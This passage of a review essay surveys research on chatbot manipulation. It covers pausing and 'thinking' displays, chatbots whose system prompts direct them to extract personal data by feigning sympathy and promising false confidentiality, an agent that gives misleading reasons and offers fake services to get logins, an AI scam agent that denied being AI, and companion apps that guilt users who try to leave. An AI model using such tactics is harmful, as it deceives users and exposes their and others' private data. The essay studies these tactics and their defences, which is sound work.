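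Waiting can also help people judge a machine's advice more accurately. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, gave people simple visual recognition tasks with advice from an algorithm. When the algorithm was slower, people followed good advice more and bad advice somewhat less. In interviews, they said they used the wait to reflect on the task and compare their own estimate with the algorithm's. Such a delay helps people resist bad advice only if they have something to check it against, and someone waiting for a reply after describing a painful breakup may have no estimate of their own.

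The effect of a delay also depends on the medium. In Maslych, Katebi and colleagues' *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), people talked aloud with animated characters, and longer delays reduced their trust and willingness to continue. Most said they would use the fastest version. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that three seconds of silence on a voice call can seem like a connection error.

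### Filling the wait with visible "thinking"

Many chatbots now fill the wait with text that appears to show the model's thoughts. In 2025, Samuel Cox proposed that such text might promise not to judge the user, and Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *Watching AI Think*. They asked 234 people in the United States to tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a recent situation that had upset them. These were participants' own problems, unlike the stories in the pausing experiment.

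For five seconds before the chatbot answered, one group saw a statement that it aimed to be empathetic and supportive. Another group saw a statement that it would rely on expert knowledge, and a third saw no statement.

| Rating | Supportive statement | Expert statement | No statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional responsiveness (out of 100) | 49 | 39 | 35 |
| Understanding and trust (out of 100) | 65 | 72 | 62 |
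| Warmth (out of 7) | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.0 |

The supportive statement made the chatbot seem more emotionally responsive than the expert statement or no statement, and warmer than no statement. The expert statement raised understanding and trust compared with no statement. Both statements stayed on the screen for five seconds, so the difference in emotional responsiveness between them must come from the wording rather than the wait. This suggests that labels like "Assistant is reflecting quietly" may account for part of what looked like an effect of silence.

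Participants were responding to statements about the chatbot's intentions that had no influence on its advice. GPT-4o wrote the statements separately, and the researchers used the same prompt to produce the advice for every group. One participant said, "It let me be more open with it," but the study did not measure disclosure, and each conversation contained only one user message, sent before any statement appeared.

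The display also backfired with some people. One complained that "the effort displayed did not match the outcome". Jiang and colleagues describe a similar risk with pauses. They compare a pause to a promissory note, because a long wait leads the user to expect a reply worth waiting for.

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) suggests that showing people a model's reasoning makes them worse at deciding when to ignore the model. In one phase, participants had a crucial piece of information, and the researchers told them the AI lacked it. They still agreed with the AI more often when they saw a brief version of its reasoning (81.3%) than when they saw none (77.3%). A longer version made almost no further difference (81.7%), so the detail of the argument was apparently not what persuaded them.

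In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi and colleagues (2025) classify related techniques as "dark patterns", manipulative designs that steer users in ways they may not intend. These include excessive follow-up questions that prolong a conversation, and long dialogues from which a model infers the user's beliefs or preferences. A question like "Can you tell me a bit more about what you mean?" could be part of either pattern or of good counselling.

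Tan and colleagues call hesitation and slow pacing that simulate thought "performative deliberation". They argue that designers who use timing to influence users should tell users so or let them control the timing, since users cannot easily check how long the system needed. They also worry that people who know little about a subject may be especially likely to overtrust a slow answer.

### The researchers' warning and their five safeguards

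Jiang and colleagues say a chatbot like theirs could offer cheap support to many people, including those who avoid therapy because of stigma. But they warn that a chatbot good at encouraging trust and disclosure also creates "profound ethical risks".

One risk is emotional harm. A generic reply after a long silence could hurt someone in distress more than a quick generic reply would, and in a crisis the silence itself could feel like abandonment. The paper recommends long pauses only when the system is confident that it has something useful to say.

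The other is that someone could exploit the trust, either to violate users' privacy or to manipulate them. Against this they propose five safeguards:

| Safeguard | Intended to protect against |
| --- | --- |
| On-device processing, which runs the model on the user's own phone or computer | Privacy violations |
| Deletion of data under the user's control | Privacy violations |
| Strict content guardrails, which limit what the chatbot may say | Manipulation |
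| Continuous auditing of how the chatbot behaves | Manipulation |
| Transparency and user consent | Both, alongside the other four |

They tested none of the five. Their chatbot sent participants' messages over the internet to OpenAI's GPT-4o instead of processing them on the device. Participants did consent to the study and to the use of their data.

Transparency may be the hardest of the five to reconcile with the design. The researchers kept the names of the strategies off the screen because a message like "Empathic Silence strategy activated" could break the user's immersion. They also suggest starting new users on a fast chatbot and introducing the pauses gradually, so people get used to them. This might reduce irritation, but it would make the technique harder to notice.

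They also suggest a more transparent design, a slider that lets users choose a pace between "Efficient" and "Reflective". Users would then know that the pauses were deliberate. The experiment does not show whether pauses would still feel caring to users who had chosen them.

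## Chatbots instructed to collect personal information

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) built chatbots to collect personal data, whereas Jiang and colleagues designed their pausing chatbot to support people. Zhan and Carrillo's paper, *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, describes a randomised trial of how well the data-collecting chatbots worked. The 502 participants did not know until afterwards that the study was about disclosure.

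### Four sets of instructions

The researchers wrote four system prompts and ran each on three models that anyone can download: Mistral 7B and a small and a large version of Meta's Llama 3. This gave 12 chatbots, and 40 to 45 participants used each one.

| Version | Instructions in general terms |
| --- | --- |
| Benign | Hold an ordinary conversation |
| Direct | Ask openly for personal information |
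| User-benefit | Help with the user's request first, then ask |
| Reciprocal | Help, then ask, while also offering sympathy, telling short stories about other people's experiences, avoiding judgement and promising confidentiality |

Zhan and colleagues use "reciprocal" more broadly than Moon did, since their chatbot offers kindness and other people's stories as well as confidences. If a fraudster ran the chatbot, its promise of confidentiality would be a lie. In the trial, the university kept all the chats on its own servers.

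The researchers recruited participants on Prolific and paid them $4 for about 20 minutes, including a questionnaire. Participants could talk about anything they liked. At the end, the researchers explained the study's real purpose and let people withdraw their data. They excluded 98 of the 600 people who finished for failing attention checks, hardly chatting or answering the questionnaire carelessly.

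The researchers counted disclosures by having another language model search each chat for 103 kinds of personal information, from ages to credit card numbers. A chat's score was the number of items the model found. One researcher coded 60 chats by hand, and the two sets of labels agreed well (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). A hobby and an illness each added one item to the score, and false answers counted the same as true ones.

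### More data or truer data

The direct and user-benefit versions collected the most items, with no significant difference between them. The reciprocal version collected significantly fewer than either, but significantly more than the benign version, which collected almost nothing.

Zhan and colleagues had expected the user-benefit version to come first. It may have failed to beat the direct version because the two behaved alike. In 54% of its chats, the direct version helped with the user's request before asking for anything, although its instructions did not tell it to.

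The questionnaire asked participants whether they had given the chatbot false information. The researchers then took 70 people who said they had and 70 who said they had not, and compared their answers to the chatbot with Prolific's records. They could check 61 of these people. Of the 41 who admitted giving false information, 40 had done so, and of the 20 who said they had been truthful, 17 had been.

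| Version | Items collected | Share of the 40 confirmed fakers | Chats with signs of discomfort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | Most | 40% (16 people) | 33.6% |
| User-benefit | Most | 42.5% (17 people) | 19% |
| Reciprocal | Fewer | 10% (4 people) | None reported |
| Benign | Almost none | 7.5% (3 people) | Not reported |

These percentages show how the 40 people who lied were divided among the versions, not how often people lied to each one. People who talked to the benign chatbot disclosed so little that they had few chances to lie. Comparing the three malicious versions is more informative, because all three asked for personal information about equally often. In the questionnaire, participants across the whole sample also reported giving more false and incomplete data to the direct and user-benefit versions than to the other two.

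Participants also saw the reciprocal version as less of a privacy risk than the direct and user-benefit versions. It did not differ significantly from the benign version in how much participants trusted it or in whether they found its questions relevant and justified.

For these reasons, Zhan and colleagues call reciprocity the "clear winner". They sometimes overstate its success, as when they describe it as the most effective way of collecting more data. Their statement that the reciprocal chatbots elicited "less but more truthful data" is more accurate.

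Whether that is better for the collector depends on what the data is for. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the direct version gets ten items from each person, four of them false, and the reciprocal version gets seven, one of them false. Both get six true items, but only 60% of the direct version's data is true, compared with 86% of the reciprocal version's. A fraudster who wants to impersonate someone to a bank would much prefer the reciprocal version's data, since one wrong answer could end the attempt. Someone building rough profiles of thousands of people might not care. The paper does not estimate how many true items each version collected, so the direct version may still have collected more.

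The trial also doesn't show that sympathy makes people disclose more. In 85% of its chats, the benign chatbot rarely asked for personal information, so much of the difference between it and the others is probably due to their asking more often. The fairest test of sympathy compares the reciprocal version with the user-benefit version, since both helped first and then asked. In that comparison, sympathy was associated with fewer items of personal information, more honesty and less discomfort. A fifth version that was sympathetic but not instructed to ask would have shown the effect of sympathy alone.

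### Interrogated or befriended

One participant wrote of the direct version, "I felt like I was being interrogated." It tended to ask where someone lived and then ask for the exact city or area. Others gave it obviously fake names, such as "Josh (fictitious for safety reasons)". Many were vague instead, giving an age range or saying only that they came from a small city.

Some participants objected that the questions did not fit the conversation. One who was thinking of changing jobs described awkward colleagues and poor pay to the user-benefit version, which then asked for a name and age. The participant had expected questions about skills and had to repeat the original request to get the conversation back on track. Another, who had been talking freely about siblings, was "odd and distracted" after the chatbot suddenly asked for contact details.

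The reciprocal version asked questions that followed from what people had just said. One participant, who planned to act on the chatbot's advice, said, "I feel like I'm chatting with a friend on a messaging app." Another noticed that the chatbot was asking for personal information but found it polite and kind, saying, "That gave me some reassurance, so I didn't really mind."

In terms of the privacy calculus, the chatbot's manners had lowered this participant's perceived risk, even though the participant could see the collection happening.

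A few people reacted badly to the reciprocal version too, because they found its stories about other people inauthentic, much as participants did with the robot that described supposed conversations with others. One participant told it, "You don't need it. You're just an AI." No one complained about the supportive tone. Zhan and colleagues suggest that a more capable attacker could keep the support and drop the stories for users who disliked them.

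### The web form and the figure of 12.5

A fraudster could also collect personal details with a form. For comparison, the researchers recruited another 50 people and invited them to fill one in before a chat, in return for a more personalised experience. Only 12 (24%) entered anything, and the three who completed every field all gave false information.

The researchers compared this with the two chatbots that had collected the most, both running on the large Llama model. Of the 40 people who talked to the user-benefit version, 39 disclosed personal information, as did 40 of the 43 who talked to the reciprocal version.

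The chatbots also drew out much more detailed personal information than the form did. The form's open question produced answers like "I like country music". A participant who asked the reciprocal chatbot for honeymoon advice ended up telling it when and where the wedding would be, how old the couple were when they met, and that the participant's mother opposed the marriage.

However, the form was easy to refuse. It was marked optional and had a button for continuing without it, while a person in a chat has to ignore or decline each question. It also appeared before participants had received any help. The comparison therefore shows that a conversation can collect far more than an optional form shown in advance, but not how much of the difference is due to sympathy, the help already given or the missing button. The 50 people were also a separate group recruited later, not a randomly assigned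 part of the trial.

News coverage of the trial may have given readers a larger number. King's College London's press release, *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), states that malicious chatbots can get users to reveal "up to 12.5 times more" personal information. The release does not explain the calculation, and the number does not appear in the paper. It also does not match the comparison with the form, since 97.5% is only about four times 24%.

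The 12.5 figure most likely compares the average number of items that one of the malicious chatbots collected with the average for a benign one. If so, the ratio is not very informative, because the benign average was close to zero. A malicious chatbot that collects ten items gets 12.5 times as many as a benign one that collects 0.8, but 25 times as many as one that collects 0.4. The release also describes the reciprocal strategy as the most effective immediately after giving the figure, so a reader could easily assume the 12.5 refers to that strategy, although the other two malicious versions collected more.

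### How far the trial carries over

All three models date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than the ones people use now. In the trial, the large Llama model collected more personal information than either small model. Mistral often stopped asking for it after two or three exchanges and just answered questions. Current models follow long instructions more reliably, so they would probably collect more. But a model that follows these instructions too closely can draw attention to its questioning. The large Llama model asked several questions at once, and participants noticed, with one replying, "Those are a lot of questions, one at a time maybe?"

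The researchers also gave the same instructions to GPT-4o and found that its replies to invented messages resembled those of the models they used. No participant talked to GPT-4o, so this shows only that it would ask similar questions.

The participants could have been either more or less open than ordinary users. Each had completed at least 500 paid tasks on Prolific, where questions about age and employment are routine, and they may have trusted a university. But many gave the chatbot false answers about details that Prolific already held and the researchers could look up. This suggests they were protecting themselves from the chatbot as they would outside a study.

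Participants mostly disclosed information that was not very sensitive. Age, hobbies and country came up most often, followed by gender, nationality and job title. Health conditions and income were less common. A combination of such facts can still identify someone, but the trial does not show that a chatbot can easily get a stranger's medical history or bank details. Each participant had only one short conversation. Someone who talked to a sympathetic chatbot daily for a month might tell it much more, or might start to wonder why it was asking questions.

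### Information about other people

Some participants disclosed information about other people. In the honeymoon conversation, the participant told the chatbot that their mother disapproved of the marriage. The mother had not consented to this disclosure and probably never learned of it. The participant who talked about siblings shared names, addresses, occupations and childhood memories.

Zhan and colleagues call this interdependent privacy, meaning that one person's privacy depends on what others reveal. This interdependence limits any defence that relies on the user's consent or caution. A careful user can withhold her own address, but she cannot ask for advice about a quarrel with her brother without describing him. The reciprocal version may be especially good at collecting information about other people, since people who want sympathy usually talk about their relationships. However,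 the researchers did not report separate counts of such information.

Participants had agreed that the anonymised chats could be published, but the researchers decided against it because, even with names and addresses removed, a few career dates and a change of city might be enough for someone to find a participant on LinkedIn.

### An agent that changes its approach

The chatbots in the trial asked for any personal information they could get. In *Power of Words*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that seeks a particular kind of information, such as financial or medical details, and changes its approach from turn to turn.

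Before each reply, a language model estimates from the conversation how willing the user is to share and how precise their answers are. A fixed rule then selects one of four approaches: moving gradually from an ordinary topic to a private one, saying something wrong about the user to invite a correction, mentioning what other people do, or giving a misleading reason for needing the information. Finally, a model rewrites the reply to make it seem less intrusive.

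The researchers recruited 84 adults, with an average age of 24, through WeChat groups in China in November 2024. Most were university students. Each had nine short chats about study, work or everyday life. Some talked to the adaptive version, while others talked to a version that used a single approach throughout or picked one at random each turn. A baseline version had the same hidden goal and rewriting step but used none of the four approaches. The baseline was therefore a malicious chatbot, unlike the benign one in the trial by Zhan and colleagues.

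Three percentages from the paper need some unpacking.

| Reported result | What it measures | With the approaches | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 205.4% increase | Chats that yielded at least one item of the targeted kind | 61.7% | 20.2% |
| 60.6% increase | Chats that yielded any personal information, when the chatbot had no particular target | 85.9% | 53.5% |
| 73.3% success rate | Chats that yielded the targeted kind, adaptive version only | 73.3% | 32.7% |

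The 60.6% increase is in the share of chats, not in the amount of information. The number of items per chat rose by about 31%, from 1.73 to 2.26.

The 205.4% figure is harder to accept, because the paper gives two different baselines, 20.2% and 32.7%, for what seems to be the same measure and does not explain why. The success rates it lists for the six versions that used the approaches average about 57%, which would be an increase of about 75% over the 32.7% baseline. The paper also reports that the version that mentioned what other people do obtained targeted information in 53.5% of chats but only 0.31 targeted items per chat, which cannot both be true if they count the same thing.

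Adapting the approach also seems to have added less than the 73.3% success rate suggests, because the version that only gave misleading reasons succeeded in 63.3% of chats. The study had seven versions, each tested with and without a particular target, so the 14 groups averaged six people each. In groups that small, one or two talkative participants could account for a gap of ten percentage points.

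More worryingly, when the chatbot targeted information that people use to prove who they are, people disclosed some in about 44% of chats, compared with none when it had no target. In one chat, a student wanted help managing time before exams. The chatbot offered to send reminders, although it could not send them, and the student gave it a phone number. In another, the chatbot was helping an employee with files when it offered to connect to their work system and asked for the login details. The employee refused because company policy prohibited sharing passwords, and the chatbot went back to helping with the files.

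The employee already had a firm rule, and it worked without their having to decide whether to believe the offer of a system connection. Judging each request on its merits might have failed, because that offer and the reminder service were both plausible.

Zhang and colleagues did not check whether the disclosures were true, which they say was to protect participants' anonymity. Participants said afterwards that they had used genuine information. But the trial by Zhan and colleagues found that unwelcome questions make people lie, so some of those phone numbers and identity details may have been invented.

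The paper also concludes that the technique works equally well with different models, including one small enough to run on an ordinary computer. However, the three models it compared only assessed the user and planned, while GPT-4o wrote every reply that participants saw. The result suggests that a small model can do the planning, but it doesn't show that one can write equally persuasive replies.

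### How users explained the questions

People who talked to the adaptive chatbot mostly thought it was trying to do a good job. One participant thought it asked questions to get the information it needed to help with the task. This belief is reasonable, because good advisers do ask questions, as an accountant does about a client's income.

Politeness also played a part. "I feel hard to refuse the chatbot due to its enthusiastic appearance," said another participant. Participants who complained usually said the chatbot had gone off topic or sounded robotic. They took odd questions as a sign of poor quality rather than an attempt to collect their data.

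Participants trusted the adaptive version more than the baseline when the chatbot had no particular target, but trust did not differ significantly between versions when it had one. Zhang and colleagues conclude from such ratings and comments that users did not detect the manipulation. The ratings are indirect evidence, though, since a person can be suspicious of a chatbot and still find it useful. And because the baseline also hid its purpose, the comparison cannot show whether people would have rated an honest chatbot differently.

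Interviews with users of ordinary chatbots suggest that this way of thinking is common. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 people in the United States who had at some point found a chatbot empathetic. Most did not believe that it shared their feelings or cared about them, but they still told it more sensitive things than they otherwise would have, because it seemed to understand their situation in depth and gave useful help.

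Reminding users that a chatbot has no feelings therefore looks like a weak safeguard, because most of these people did not believe it had any.

### Malicious chatbots on public platforms

An attacker could reach people without building a website. OpenAI's GPT Store already offered more than three million customised versions of ChatGPT, made by outsiders, when Zhan and colleagues published their trial. Poe, FlowGPT and Character.AI also let people create a chatbot by writing instructions for it. Many of these chatbots can legitimately ask personal questions, as when a meal planner asks about allergies.

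Some customised chatbots also connect to outside services, through which their makers can extract the data. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) found that 109 of 500 sampled chatbots in the store relied on such services. This isn't evidence of wrongdoing, since some chatbots need outside data to work, such as those that report the weather. A better warning sign is a chatbot that collects more data than its task requires, which *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) looked for in a sample of 10,000.

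The experiments by Zhan and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues show that the method works on people and takes little skill. Neither team searched the stores for chatbots like their own, so their work doesn't show how many criminals use it. Participants in the trial said they would be about as willing to give the same information to a commercial chatbot such as ChatGPT, so a familiar brand on a malicious chatbot would probably not make them more cautious.

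Zhan and colleagues want platforms to audit the chatbots they host. A platform is well placed to do this because it can read a chatbot's instructions, which users cannot. But it cannot read the instructions of a chatbot that runs on someone else's server, and the smaller models in the trial could run on hardware an individual can afford.

### Newer models and the effect of memory

*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026), a study of much newer models, suggests that a chatbot can draw out personal facts even without being instructed to. The study simulated 300 users, each with 24 attributes, such as age, income and citizenship, taken from a real respondent to a US census survey. Another model played each user in 80 conversations with an ordinary assistant. The assistant ran on one of four models, including two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, with or without memory of earlier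 conversations.

The assistant gave better replies with memory, but its records eventually revealed more about the user. The first message of a conversation contained a specific personal fact about equally often with and without memory. After the assistant's first reply, 18.5% of users' messages contained such a fact with memory, compared with 12.1% without it.

This happens because the assistant uses what it remembers. For example, a user mentions changing shifts, and in a later conversation the assistant assumes she works shifts. She confirms this and adds a detail, which the assistant records and uses in its next reply. If the assistant assumes something false, she can correct it only by revealing the truth. One of the approaches in *Power of Words* was designed to do this, but here it is a side effect of trying to be helpful.

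Refusing to answer can also reveal information. Simulated users without health insurance declined to discuss insurance more often than those who had it, and a refusal shifted the model's next prediction towards "not covered".

Instructing the assistant not to state or assume personal attributes reduced leakage to about the level without memory, while preserving most of the improvement in its replies. Filtering what users said worked less well because it reduced the quality of the replies as well as the leakage.

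The users were simulated, and a model may confirm an assumption more readily than a person would. Kaneko and colleagues also ran a pilot with eight people, and in every case the assistant with memory was the first to work out more of their attributes. The remedy works only if the operator wants to use it, so it would help with a careless company but not with a fraudster.

### Detecting the attempt

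When the operator is the attacker, protection has to come from outside the chatbot, such as from a second model that monitors the conversation. *Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in this role on 300 invented conversations between a renter and someone offering a home. In 240 of them, the other party was running a scam to obtain documents, money or something similar. The monitoring model received each conversation in stages, and at each stage it could let the conversation continue, advise the renter to verify something, issue a warning or stop the conversation.

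None of the models explicitly encouraged the renter to do anything unsafe, but the share of scams in which a model intervened ranged from 0% to 96.3%. A test that checks only for bad advice would therefore miss a model's failure to intervene.

Models that did intervene often misidentified the problem, which matters because people act on the reason they are given. If the landlord is genuine but the payment link isn't, a renter told to check the landlord's identity will do so, feel reassured and pay. The five models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and stronger ones are now available. The scammers' messages were also fixed in advance, whereas an adaptive chatbot could change its story after a warning.

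Warnings can make people less likely to follow a chatbot's manipulative recommendations, even if they never spot the manipulation themselves. In Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues' *AI Watchdog* (2026), timely warnings cut the share of manipulative recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%, although 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message. Those messages tried to influence choices, such as travel plans, and did not ask for personal data.

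A request for data may be harder to detect than a bad recommendation. Zhan and colleagues point out that a good detector would have to account for context, because telling a doctor's chatbot about an illness is appropriate and telling a shopping assistant usually isn't. The reciprocal chatbot creates a context in which personal questions seem appropriate. If a detector analyzed only the conversation, the exchange would look like a person describing a problem and a sympathetic listener asking about it.

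## Experiments on influence through trust and personal details

A chatbot's operator could influence users through their trust or through the personal details it has recorded, and it can have either without the other. Some evidence suggests that trust makes people easier to influence, but most of it is indirect. Personal details have so far added less to a chatbot's persuasive power than many people feared.

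### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Companies market companion apps as friends, partners or confidants, and many users say goodbye to them instead of closing the app without a word. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations across three sets of chat logs. A goodbye signals that the user is about to leave, and most of these companies make money from users' attention through advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases.

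The researchers tested how chatbots on six apps reply when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the chatbot before sending a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app, 1,200 in all, and two of them judged which replies were emotionally manipulative. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. The paper's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the other five apps. With Flourish included, the average would be 31.2%.

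These rates do not show that the companies planned the replies. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters picked at random, so a possessive reply might come from how someone wrote the character. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from developers' instructions or from training.

They then tested five of the six tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each person chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4, said goodbye as instructed, and received either a neutral or a manipulative reply. Participants could then leave or keep chatting.

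| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Leaving hurts the chatbot | 21% | 0.93 | 42 |
| The user must answer first | 20% | 1.46 | 55 |
| The user will miss something | 16% | 3.60 | 98 |
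| The chatbot holds the user back by force | 13% | 1.59 | 63 |
| The chatbot ignores the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

Every tactic kept people chatting longer. The paper describes the largest effect as a 14-fold boost, but the ratio is high because most people who got a neutral farewell sent nothing more. In absolute terms, hinting that the user would miss something added about three messages and 80 seconds to the conversation.

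Curiosity accounted for much of the effect of the hint. With all five tactics, anger helped explain why people sent more messages, though not why they spent more time, and some wrote back only to object. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving. About 43% replied politely, including one person who wrote "You take care of yourself too", which fits Nass and Moon's account of manners as a habit people carry over to machines.

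Trust may have had little to do with the hint's effect. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one. But ten more minutes is too short to form a relationship, and the appeals to guilt might work better on someone who has used an app for a year.

The most effective manipulative tactic, the hint, did not seem to drive customers away. In one experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the exchanges and imagined being the user. Their average intention to quit the app, out of 100, was 46 after a neutral farewell, 70 after the chatbot claimed to be hurt, and 74 after it held the user back by force. After the hint it was 43, a difference from neutral that could be due to chance, even though people rated the hint as more manipulative. Customer complaints are therefore unlikely to get rid of the tactic.

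### A simulated romance scam

The strongest evidence that a language model can use people's trust to get them to comply with requests comes from a study of fraud. In a romance-baiting scam, criminals spend weeks or months befriending someone online, then talk them into a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) simulated the befriending stage over seven days through platonic conversations.

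Each of the 22 participants exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners and believed that both were human. One was a person from a researcher's university who had received six hours of training. The other was an AI agent that ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

Participants trusted the AI more overall (p = 0.007). The difference was clear for emotional trust and feelings of connection, but less clear for how reliable they considered each partner (p = 0.076). The pausing chatbot in the career conversation had a similar effect, raising affective trust but not cognitive trust. Participants also sent most of their messages to the AI, and one called its company "almost addictive".

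The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people) to install its app, and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). The strength of this evidence depends on how many people installed both apps. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time if all four people who installed the human partners' app also installed the AI's, and about 18% of the time if nobody installed both. The gap may also reflect the apps themselves, since the human partners recommended a puzzle game and the AI recommended a productivity app, which some people may have found more useful.

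The human partners were beginners, so the study does not show that an AI would outperform an experienced criminal. Gressel and colleagues also point out that installing an app is a much smaller step than handing over savings. On the other hand, most participants came from a university community and were probably better than average at spotting a fake.

The participants trusted an agent they believed was a person, so the result applies more to undisclosed chatbots than to those people know are chatbots. A few participants became suspicious during the week, but nearly all of them explained their suspicions away. One asked the agent directly whether it was using AI and believed its denial.

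### Whether trust causes the influence

In the scam study, the AI was more trusted and more persuasive, but it may have been persuasive for other reasons. Testing whether trust itself matters requires changing how trustworthy a chatbot seems while keeping its arguments the same.

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes an experiment with 407 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read experts' advice on a flood-protection budget for a fictional city, then talked to a chatbot that argued against the experts. Every version of the chatbot made the same arguments, but some added greetings, praise and emojis, and some explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's job or hobbies.

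Warmth alone and tailoring alone each made the chatbot about seven points less persuasive on a 100-point scale, but a chatbot with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. Neither change significantly affected how much people trusted the chatbot or what they decided about the budget. With every version, more than half of the people who had first approved the experts' budget later rejected it.

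People who considered the chatbot more competent moved further towards its view. Those who felt more emotional trust moved less, once the researchers accounted for perceived competence. If that pattern held generally, building emotional trust would be a poor way to change someone's mind about a budget. But participants rated their trust after making the decision, so the decision may have affected their ratings. The chatbot's warmth was also superficial, such as saying "Great question" and adding an emoji, so the result may not apply to a chatbot that sends someone attentive messages for a week.

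Other experiments also found that a chatbot's influence on people doesn't always depend on how much they like it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews work on charity appeals in which a chatbot's emotional language or personality changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing their donations. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), short conversations with a chatbot shifted people's moral judgements, even though they found it no more likeable or convincing than a neutral one.

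An AI agent with a hidden aim can steer people towards harmful choices even without being given psychological tactics. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) reports a trial in which 233 people discussed financial and emotional decisions with an AI agent. In the financial decisions, 62% moved towards harmful options when the agent was secretly steering them there, compared with 36% when the agent was neutral. In the emotional decisions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Giving the steering agent a set of established psychological tactics made no further difference.

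Trusting a chatbot's motives may matter more than liking it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people saw one of two notices before discussing a policy with a chatbot. The notices differed only in that one also described the chatbot's persuasive intent and practices. This addition reduced persuasion by 6.8 points. Participants did not leave the conversation any earlier, so they seem to have discounted what the chatbot said.

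A warning does not always protect people, though. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose a book using either a search page or a chatbot. With ordinary search placement, about 22% picked a sponsored book. When the chatbot actively promoted the sponsored books, 61% picked one, and more than half still did when they knew in advance that it would promote certain products. The share was lower, at 41%, when the chatbot was instructed to hide its intent.

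*The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though its advice was objectively worse.

### Arguments tailored to demographic facts

Two large experiments from 2025 seem to conflict on whether personal details make an AI more persuasive. In the first, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*) had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Their opponent was either another person or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

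Participants who debated GPT-4 when it had the six facts had 81.2% higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's side than participants who debated a person without the facts. This means that when GPT-4 and the human opponent differed in persuasiveness, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. The same facts did not make human opponents measurably more persuasive.

That comparison changes both the opponent and the information, so the effect of the information alone is the difference between GPT-4 with the facts and GPT-4 without them. The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) attributed that figure to a calculation error and replaced it with 0.07. The facts raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase.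 The study therefore shows that GPT-4 with personal facts outperformed people, but it does not establish that the facts were the reason.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested personalisation on a far larger scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which also appeared in *Science*. In their three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it. The researchers also trained some models to use this information along with nine demographic and political facts about the participant.

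| | Salvi and colleagues | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal data | Six demographic facts | Opinion and reasons, plus nine other facts for some models |
| Outcome | Agreement on a five-point scale after a formal debate | Agreement on a 100-point scale after a conversation |
| Number of people | 900, of whom 150 faced GPT-4 with their details | 76,977 |
| Comparison for the main result | A human opponent without personal data | AI without personal data |
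| Main result | 81.2% higher odds of agreement | 0.43 points more persuasion |

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, personalisation added at most one point to a model's persuasiveness, whichever method they used. Telling a model to use plenty of facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with telling it only to be persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

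After the correction, the two studies barely conflict. Salvi and colleagues' estimate is uncertain enough to be compatible with a tiny benefit from personal data, like the one Hackenburg and colleagues found. The choice of baseline explains most of the apparent disagreement. Yazan and colleagues describe a similar case. Lin and colleagues analysed three political experiments and found that personalisation was the most effective strategy, but when a fourth experiment added a group that got no personalised answers, the difference was no longer significant.

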